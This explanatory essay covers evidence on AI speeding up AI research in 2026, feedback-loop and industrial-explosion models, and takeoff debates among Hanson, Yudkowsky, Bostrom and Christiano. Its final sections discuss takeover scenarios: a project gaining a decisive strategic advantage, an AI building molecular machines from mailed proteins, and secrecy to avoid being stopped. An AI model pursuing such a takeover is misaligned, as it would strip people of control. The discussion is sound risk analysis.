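When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute going to "internal coding inference", meaning AI agents writing code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues think that spending on inference is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. The increase shows that OpenAI finds the agents worth the compute, but it doesn't show how much research they produce.

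OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day. Experiments per researcher reached a record, though the company also had much more compute than in 2025. An hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of human work, because an agent can spend it on a failed attempt. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

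### From faster researchers to faster progress

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. People often misjudge how much AI helps them, and in METR's survey of technical workers the range was 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

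Even a true fourfold productivity gain would not make AI progress four times as fast, because experiments still take time and compute. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate, guessing that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast.

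The best outside evidence on actual progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

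Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind this conclusion, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

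METR also guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

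Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own estimate was similar, however. In August, it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by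 mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

A company's own version of an index may favour its own models. The writer Ramez Naam used Claude to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public ECI scale and found a less impressive jump. The conversion may contain errors, since its score for Claude 3 Opus, an older model, doesn't match the published one.

Acceleration can also have causes other than the feedback loop. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, found that the best public scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, before coding agents were widely used. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts at about the same date, so the doubling it found at Anthropic came on top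 of this earlier acceleration.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace, the acceleration may not be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues test for this by multiplying the strengths of the steps in the loop. With outside inputs held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

r × u × s > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, u is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point, and s is the number of ECI points gained for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

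They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year. They set s at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. Doubling efficiency then adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. With these values, the condition becomes

u > 1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To reach the threshold, one more point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

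For a rough estimate of the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues go back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and evidence that AI made engineers faster was inconclusive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research effort had risen fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's survey suggests, the gain per point would be

u = ln 4/16 ≈ 0.09

The product r × u × s is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. For the product to reach that threshold, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

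All three inputs are weak:

- **The gain per point (u).** The fourfold figure is an estimate by staff of their own output, and human labour is only part of research effort, so 9% is probably too high. The survey also asked about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are the gap to Opus 4.8.
- **The returns to research (r).** The threefold yearly growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 study, and a newer estimate puts it at tenfold. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. But spending on AI agents has also grown quickly. If total research effort had grown fivefold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be about 23%.
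- **The effect of efficiency on capability (s).** The value of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equivalent increase in training compute. It would be wrong for a fixed stock of chips if many improvements work well only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

The calculation also averages over 16 points, which could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose research effort grew only 1.25-fold over the first eight points and 3.2-fold over the last eight. The overall gain would still be fourfold, but the recent gain per point would be 14.5%, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be growing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

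Chan and colleagues rely on this calibration to conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The calibration is weak evidence for either claim, since its result changes so much with r alone. METR's later finding doesn't settle the matter, because it measures how much progress has accelerated while Anthropic's staff and compute were also growing, and the condition is about what would happen if they stopped growing.

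Some critics think that more intelligence brings smaller and smaller benefits. The economics blog Noahpinion reports that Chollet has conjectured this, which in the calibration would mean that u falls as models improve. Another writer, Teslo, blames AI's slow economic impact on poor governance and other frictions. Those frictions could hold back the economy even while research inside a laboratory sped up, so slow economic growth is poor evidence that u is falling. A better test would be whether each additional ECI point adds less to research output than the one before, but no laboratory has published such a measurement.

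### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

Even if the product rose above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model development much more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that later stalls.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. When AI halves the compute used by the second process, the total falls from 100 units to 75, so efficiency rises by 33%. Halving the second process's compute again raises efficiency by 20%, and a third halving raises it by 11%. The total can't fall below 50 units, so efficiency can at most double unless AI learns to improve the first process too. A spurt can also end because the thing AI is improving has a natural limit. If a program uses a chip at half its full capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast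 on that chip.

AI is likely to help most with tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a model cheaper to run. Testing a new network design, by contrast, may require a long and expensive training run. Anthropic has a standard test of how much Claude can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and that real training runs would speed up far less.

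Tasks like this use what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. In their model, broad capabilities also accelerate only if efficiency gains keep carrying over to them. If suitable data is so scarce that each efficiency gain improves a broad capability such as business judgement by less than the last, efficiency could improve rapidly without business judgement accelerating.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) similarly rejects the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term but describe how it could spread. While trying to improve its test scores, a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery could help it acquire abilities that are now hard to train. METR's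 estimate doesn't show how widely gains have spread, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

### Research judgement

Choosing which problems to study and which results to trust is one of the least automated parts of AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the experiment's scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

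The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, so they did much more than write code. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which is the kind of failure to expect when a system improves against a narrow measure.

Anthropic also tested models on smaller decisions. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

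In these cases, the researcher was already known to have chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results suggest that models are getting better at spotting a poor direction, but not that they choose better than researchers overall. A model that could distinguish the two situations would still be useful, because it could warn researchers only when they were about to choose badly.

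By its own measurements, OpenAI has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI also reports that people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what its agents write, and its newer model, GPT-6, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

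Anthropic argues that AI may not need excellent judgement to speed up research, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If people choose directions and AI does the rest, each person can direct much more work. But the company has already found that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it and have far more new ideas than they can pursue, and both problems make human judgement scarcer.

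### Forecasts of automated research

Forecasts of what comes next differ partly because they concern different events. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, but attaches no probability to this goal. Chan and colleagues extend recent trends and tentatively conclude that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that last months.

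An earlier forecast concerned acceleration rather than automation. In a METR study from August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

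ECI scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so if Anthropic's scores rise twice as fast, its effective compute is growing about twice as fast. If METR's central estimate is right, one leading company was a good part of the way to that threefold acceleration within 15 months of the forecast.

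## Hardware and industrial loops

The measurements in the previous section mostly concern software. AI progress also depends on the quality and number of a developer's chips, and AI could eventually increase both. These routes are slower than the software loop, but they could lead to an intelligence explosion even if better software alone did not.

### Three loops

Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the training methods, data and software used for AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research at chip designers such as Nvidia, chip manufacturers such as TSMC, and makers of chip-printing machines such as ASML. Better chips then run more AI researchers, which design still better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories. The extra chips run the AI that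 directs more robots.

| Loop | Main delay | Length of delay | Room for growth | Chance of accelerating alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training a new model | about three months | 10^12-fold | 50% |
| Chip technology | refitting factories and printing chips | many months | 10^6-fold | 65% |
| Chip production | building factories | years | 10^5-fold | 80% |

Room for growth is how far each loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits. The figure for chip production assumes that all the energy comes from Earth. Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The chances don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war.

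The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. If robots can build everything that robots and chip factories need, twice as many robots can build twice as much. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles.

Chip technology does depend on ideas, but research on it has had better returns than Thorstad's figures suggest. He cited an 18-fold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014, which is only about four doublings. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times over the same period. That is about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort, which matches Forethought's estimate for computing power per dollar. Automated research would probably get lower returns, because AI can supply the thinking but not the laboratories and test equipment, and because chips are now closer to physical limits. Forethought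 still expects more than one doubling for each doubling of effort.

### Three types of explosion

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, since it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own work as training data. Much chip expertise passes from one specialist to another, and testing a new manufacturing process requires physical experiments. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots. Each loop would keep running as the next one started, so there are three likely types of explosion:

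- **A software intelligence explosion** uses only the first loop. Whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms would control it, so power could end up with one country, probably the United States, or even one company.
- **An AI-technology explosion** adds better chips. It has a 75% chance of accelerating and could multiply effective compute 10^18-fold. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share in the power, because chip development depends on their companies.
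- **A full-stack explosion** adds more chips. It has a 90% chance of accelerating and room for 10^23-fold growth. Power would be spread most widely, and countries that can build mines, power stations and factories quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would have an advantage.

In Forethought's gradual scenario, the software and chip-technology loops are too weak to accelerate. Progress continues at about its 2020–2024 pace until the full-stack loop speeds up, and effective compute eventually doubles within months. In its rapid scenario, software first improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI finds ways to build factories faster, so the hardware loops start quickly too. Forethought notes that few people have studied the gradual case, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after a long industrial expansion.

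### How weak loops can explode together

Forethought thinks the software and chip-technology loops are more likely to accelerate together than either is alone, because each helps the other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and the extra economic output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive in this model if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the loops' combined strength by multiplying the strengths of the steps within each loop, then adding the results.

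Suppose automated researchers work on both software and chip design, r is only 0.6 in each field, and a laboratory has a fixed number of chips but can immediately replace them with better ones. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then makes software 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as efficient and chips about 1.52 times as fast.

If only software improves, the laboratory has 1.52 times as much AI labour after the first doubling of cumulative effort. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so it takes 2/1.52, or about 1.32, times as long as the first. Progress slows, and it would slow equally if only chips improved. If both improve, the gains multiply because the better software runs on the better chips. The laboratory then has 1.52 × 1.52, or about 2.3, times as much AI labour, and the next doubling takes only 87% as long as the first.

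| Doubling of cumulative effort | Months, software alone | Months, software and chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 20.9 | 9.1 |
| 4th | 27.6 | 7.9 |
| 5th | 36.4 | 6.9 |

In this example, progress accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1, and they add up to 1.2. If each loop had an r of 0.4, progress would still slow down unless economic growth also paid for enough extra chips to make up the missing 0.2.

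The sum also depends on how much each field benefits from the other. If software research gained only half as much from better chips as from better software, and chip research gained only half as much from better software as from better chips, the total would be 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and progress would slow. An estimate of the software loop alone can therefore miss an explosion, but adding more loops doesn't guarantee one.

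In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors is. Output becomes infinite within six years. Real chips take months to produce, so Ord's argument about generation times rules out literally infinite output. The more useful finding is that growth in the simulation explodes with little automation outside software.

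### Explosive growth in economic models

Economists have studied the same feedback for output as a whole. The foundational paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, first circulated in 2017. It divides production into tasks that either people or machines can do. As long as some tasks need people, an economy that keeps adding machines eventually has too few workers to go with them. If machines can do every task, this limit disappears, and output equals the number of machines multiplied by their productivity.

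If every $3 worth of machines produces $1 of output a year and the economy reinvests 30% of that output, the stock of machines grows by 10% a year, ignoring wear. If new ideas make the machines twice as productive, the stock grows by 20% a year. Growth therefore speeds up as technology improves, even if people still do all the research. If machines also do the research, a larger economy produces ideas faster, and output can become infinite in a finite time.

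According to a review by Trammell and Korinek, fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, but automating research might not. Growth could still be slow if research were automated but people still did the building.

### Why weak links hold growth back

Aghion, Jones and Jones also warned that whatever is hard to improve might limit growth. Suppose, for example, that a product costs $100 to make, of which $95 pays for work that machines can learn and $5 for work that only people can do. Every unit requires a fixed amount of each kind of work.

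| Machine work becomes | Machine cost | Human cost | Total cost | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cheaper | $95 | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| 10 times cheaper | $9.50 | $5 | $14.50 | 34% |
| 100 times cheaper | $0.95 | $5 | $5.95 | 84% |
| 1,000 times cheaper | $0.10 | $5 | $5.10 | 98% |

The human work is the same as before, but it goes from a minor expense to almost the entire cost. Making machines another thousand times cheaper would save only ten cents. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In practice it would probably be stronger, because wages would rise as the economy grew.

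Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They call the tasks that hold output back "weak links" and assume that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. Under their preferred parameter values, output would rise by less than 2% even if AI made all software free and unlimited. If AI did the same for all paid mental work, worth about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

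The gains are this small only if the rest of the economy stays as it is. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, every product needs all 20, and machines take over 19 of them. If nobody changes jobs, five people still do the last task and output can't rise. If all 100 move to that task, output can rise 20-fold. People would need time to retrain, so the small figures are a better guide to the first years of automation than to its eventual effect.

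Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI gradually automating both production and research. In one version, machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, by about 3.6% a year relative to people. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, gaining 9.5% a year. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

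The slow version is close to the dividing line. An explosion occurs when the economists' measure of overall feedback is above 1, and they calculate 0.95 for business as a whole and 2.06 for computers. The measure depends on how fast machines have been taking over tasks, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT to research about a century of automation, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the advantage they calculate for machines in business could be as small as 0.1% a year. Their work shows convincingly that weak links can delay an explosion by decades, but the dates are much less certain.

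Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. Dangers could arrive sooner, because an AI that is superhuman at a single task, such as hacking, could do great harm by breaking one link in a chain.

### Robots that build robots

The opposite starting point is to assume that machines can do all industrial work and ask how fast they could multiply. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does this with existing technology. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, imagines AI that can do any work people do at a competitive cost. He says today's systems are not close to this, but argues that such AI could also control robots. Robots would be cheap compared with workers. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would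 pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

The limit on growth is then how quickly factories, machines and power stations can produce more of themselves. If 100 general-purpose machines could build 80 new ones in a year while 10 wore out, their number would grow by 70% a year and double in about 16 months. Binder does a similar calculation for about 400 industries together, using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others and how much equipment it uses. He works out which mix of industries could expand fastest if the economy reinvested all its output. Machinery, for example, would rise from about 1% of output to 17%.

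Binder's longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how the estimate changes as he makes it more realistic. The estimates assume that factories run day and night except for normal maintenance.

| Added assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months |
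| Equipment takes one month to come into use, buildings six | 14 months |
| People consume a substantial share of output | 26 months |

Today's American economy could not start growing at this rate because it makes too little machinery and metal. In the second part of the series, Binder estimates that energy output would take about four years to double after full automation and roughly two more to double again. The calculation also assumes current methods, which are designed around human workers. The third part estimates a doubling time of four to eight months with methods better suited to robots, such as more labour-intensive techniques.

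Binder assumes no new inventions, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas does not affect his result, but growth is only exponential (p = 1). It would become super-exponential if the robots also improved their own designs or methods. Doubling the number of chips every year would not by itself speed up AI, because the supply available for AI has recently been tripling every year. But that supply has grown partly by taking a larger share of a slow-growing economy, which cannot continue forever. An industrial explosion would allow rapid growth to continue for much longer.

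### Materials, energy and regulation

Most raw materials would not limit growth for a long time. Mining is only about 1% of output in the fast-growing economy Binder describes, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large with current methods would use up most of what remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. An economy powered by nuclear energy or by solar panels with batteries would take about a year and a half to double, before allowing for construction delays and consumption. That may be optimistic for solar power, because Binder's estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which he accepts is not enough.

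Chips could be a more serious obstacle. In a discussion of the first post, one reader argued that money might not be enough to double the output of such a complex industry every year, because its most advanced equipment takes so long to build. Binder replied that chips would be only a small part of the economy's total equipment, and that expanding the industry's production could make up for long delivery times. But a small share of spending doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because an essential input can be cheap until it becomes scarce. Binder said he had not studied the chip industry in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his tables.

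He is less worried about tasks that robots cannot do. If people still had to do one task in 20, displaced workers could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. Jones and Tonetti's model also leads to an explosion if machines eventually do everything. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when, or whether, machines will learn the last few tasks.

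Regulation could slow the process at any stage. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but lists the strength of regulation among the main uncertainties. Binder thinks a complete halt would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the robots would soon become much richer than its neighbours. If economies doubled every year, a country that started two years early would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. Small differences in timing could therefore leave one country far ahead even if many took part at first, which complicates Forethought's prediction that a full-stack explosion would spread power widely.

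### Hanson's growth modes

An economy that doubled every year would grow far faster than any in history, but growth has sped up by at least this much before. In Robin Hanson's three growth modes, farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as hunting ones, and industrial economies, which doubled every 6.3 years, grew about 140 times as fast as farming ones. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one began.

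If another transition brought a similar increase in speed, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson concluded in 2000 that a growth mode with a doubling time of days could appear within the next century, though he considered the evidence weak. The evidence comes from only two transitions, and estimates of output before modern times are very uncertain. The pattern also doesn't show what causes a transition, so it is not evidence that AI would cause the next one.

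Growth that fast would need far better technology than Binder assumes. He finds that current methods would take at least about six months to double output, even with every factory running nonstop. Forethought mentions fruit flies as evidence that much faster physical growth is possible, since a fly population can double in days and each new fly has a working brain. But a fly's brain cannot be programmed like a computer chip, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to build a machine that can be.

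## One mind or many: rival accounts of the explosion

The robots and automated researchers that could drive an explosion might belong to thousands of competing owners or to a single one. Growth equations don't settle this, because they include total research labour but not who controls it. Theorists disagree about whether an explosion would happen inside one project that leaves everyone else behind, or across a whole economy or society that speeds up together.

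### Yudkowsky's local explosion

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts, most of them from late 2008, in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that one system would become far more intelligent than anything else in existence, in weeks or hours rather than years. He noted that most critics objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the claim that the rise would be local to one system.

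Hanson later summarised the scenario he doubted in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of simulated brains. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. In this scenario, a single AI and its small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then make a big innovation in the AI's software architecture that lets them advance quickly.

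Yudkowsky expected this mainly because he thought AI systems would find it hard to trade improvements. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and stores it in its own internal code, so neither can read what the other has learned. Trading is even harder if different programmers built the two systems on different designs. An AI can therefore improve its own code much more easily than it can trade the improvement to another AI, so the gains stay with the AI that made them.

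He also doubted that each AI would be expert in only one field, because a skill such as biological research draws on many general abilities. He compared an AI with only that skill to a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. Even if AIs learned to trade improvements, he thought people would not share in them, because nobody can install new algorithms in a human brain.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let a project take control of the world. A project that did so would become what he called a singleton, a single decision-making agency that no rival could challenge. A singleton could be an AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world government. Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting hours or days would probably leave one project in front, while one lasting decades would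 give others time to catch up.

The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage a laboratory gains from a given lead in time. If capability doubles every year, a laboratory six months ahead of its rival is 1.4 times as capable, but if capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

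A large lead does not guarantee control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom suspected that an AI would hesitate less than a government, but it would still have to turn its intelligence into factories, weapons or influence before anyone reacted. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could order custom proteins by post and use them to build molecular machines. Hanson answered that a week-old program would have to know enough to turn a few parcels of proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

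### Hanson's economy of shared improvements

Hanson asked his readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly uses its tools to improve one another and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help a team build better tools. In 1968, his team demonstrated a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

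Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because people wanted to be near the other people there. Anyone with a deep theory of cities could in principle build a better one on empty land and make trillions. Nobody expects this, because a city works well only when many details are right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

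He also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor pulls ahead of the rest. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when early wins make later wins easier. They shrink when competitors can copy one another, follow common standards or need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list but thought that self-improvement would make early wins count for far more.

In Hanson's alternative, as Yudkowsky summarised it, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy grows exponentially with a much shorter doubling time. Hanson defended the trading part by arguing that new technologies begin in a confusing variety of forms and then converge on standards, after which groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch.

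*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling, describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones. It could still be fast, since his growth modes suggested an economy that might double within weeks. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting the transition itself to last roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems. The post fairly objects that he gives no reason why the historical trend should continue.

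In his last major objection, Hanson estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from insignificance to outweighing the whole human economy, and he took Yudkowsky to be claiming that this could happen in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that programmers might need years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that a rise lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but not unheard-of.

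### How the debate looks in 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Hanson said that AI would need a great deal of inherited human knowledge as well as a good design, and developers have since trained language models on much of the internet. Yudkowsky had expected incompatible designs to keep improvements local, but most of these models share one basic design, the transformer, so a method from one laboratory is often useful in another. He was closer on breadth, since the same model can write code, analyse experiments and answer graduate-level science questions, unlike a group of narrow systems that trade skills.

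Yudkowsky thought it possible, though less likely, that researchers with only partial insight would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it still could not handle self-modification. He wrote that this would be a hit against him "to some degree", and it reasonably describes how language models developed. He predicted more firmly that an AI that its programmers had pushed past the level of a very smart human should at some point understand its own workings and explode, rather than simply continue to improve smoothly. Research agents that help to build their successors are a first test of that prediction.

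Secrecy could still make Yudkowsky's account, in which a single AI pulls ahead of the rest, more likely. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that laboratories already guard their methods. If laboratories hide more of their methods just as AI starts producing new ones faster, fewer improvements will spread between them.

An explosion could also go unnoticed at first. One objection to the local account is that superhuman intelligence can't explain why an AI's owners overlooked its early growth, because the AI wasn't yet superhuman. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers that during training, and for some time afterwards, developers don't know what their models can do. This makes a late discovery plausible, but it doesn't show that one system would outrun the others, since rival models might have undiscovered abilities too.

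### Christiano's smaller changes before bigger ones

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a different reason to doubt that one project could surprise the world in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. An AI slightly weaker than an incredibly intelligent one would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power. Whoever built the stronger AI would therefore be competing with a world that already had powerful AI.

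Christiano proposed a test of this "slow takeoff", which is that world output should double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Economic history gives some support to this prediction. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next seven took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. No doubling took less than a third as long as the one before it, so a jump from a doubling time of decades to one year would be unprecedented. The list also shows that the acceleration stopped after 1975, when doubling times lengthened to 20 years and then more.

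"Slow" is a misleading name for this view, because continuous change can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Its example is Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

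World output may also be a poor way to tell slow takeoffs from fast ones, as *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains how the test could go wrong. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 2% a year. Starting from 100, total output is 105 after one year, 119 after two, 169 after three and 363 after four. Output more than doubles in the fourth year without having doubled in the four years before it. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, although AI grew at the same rate throughout.

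His argument fails if some small improvement in ability produces a huge gain in power. Yudkowsky saw human evolution as light evidence for such a threshold, because human and chimpanzee brains have much the same anatomy but only humans developed science and industry. The evidence is weaker still for commercial AI, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas companies test and sell each version of their models for such work. Even without a threshold, a laboratory a few months ahead could pull away from strong rivals if doubling times became short enough.

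### Drexler's services

Hanson and Christiano both described an explosion spread over many projects. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that the explosion need not involve a self-improving agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or developing new services.

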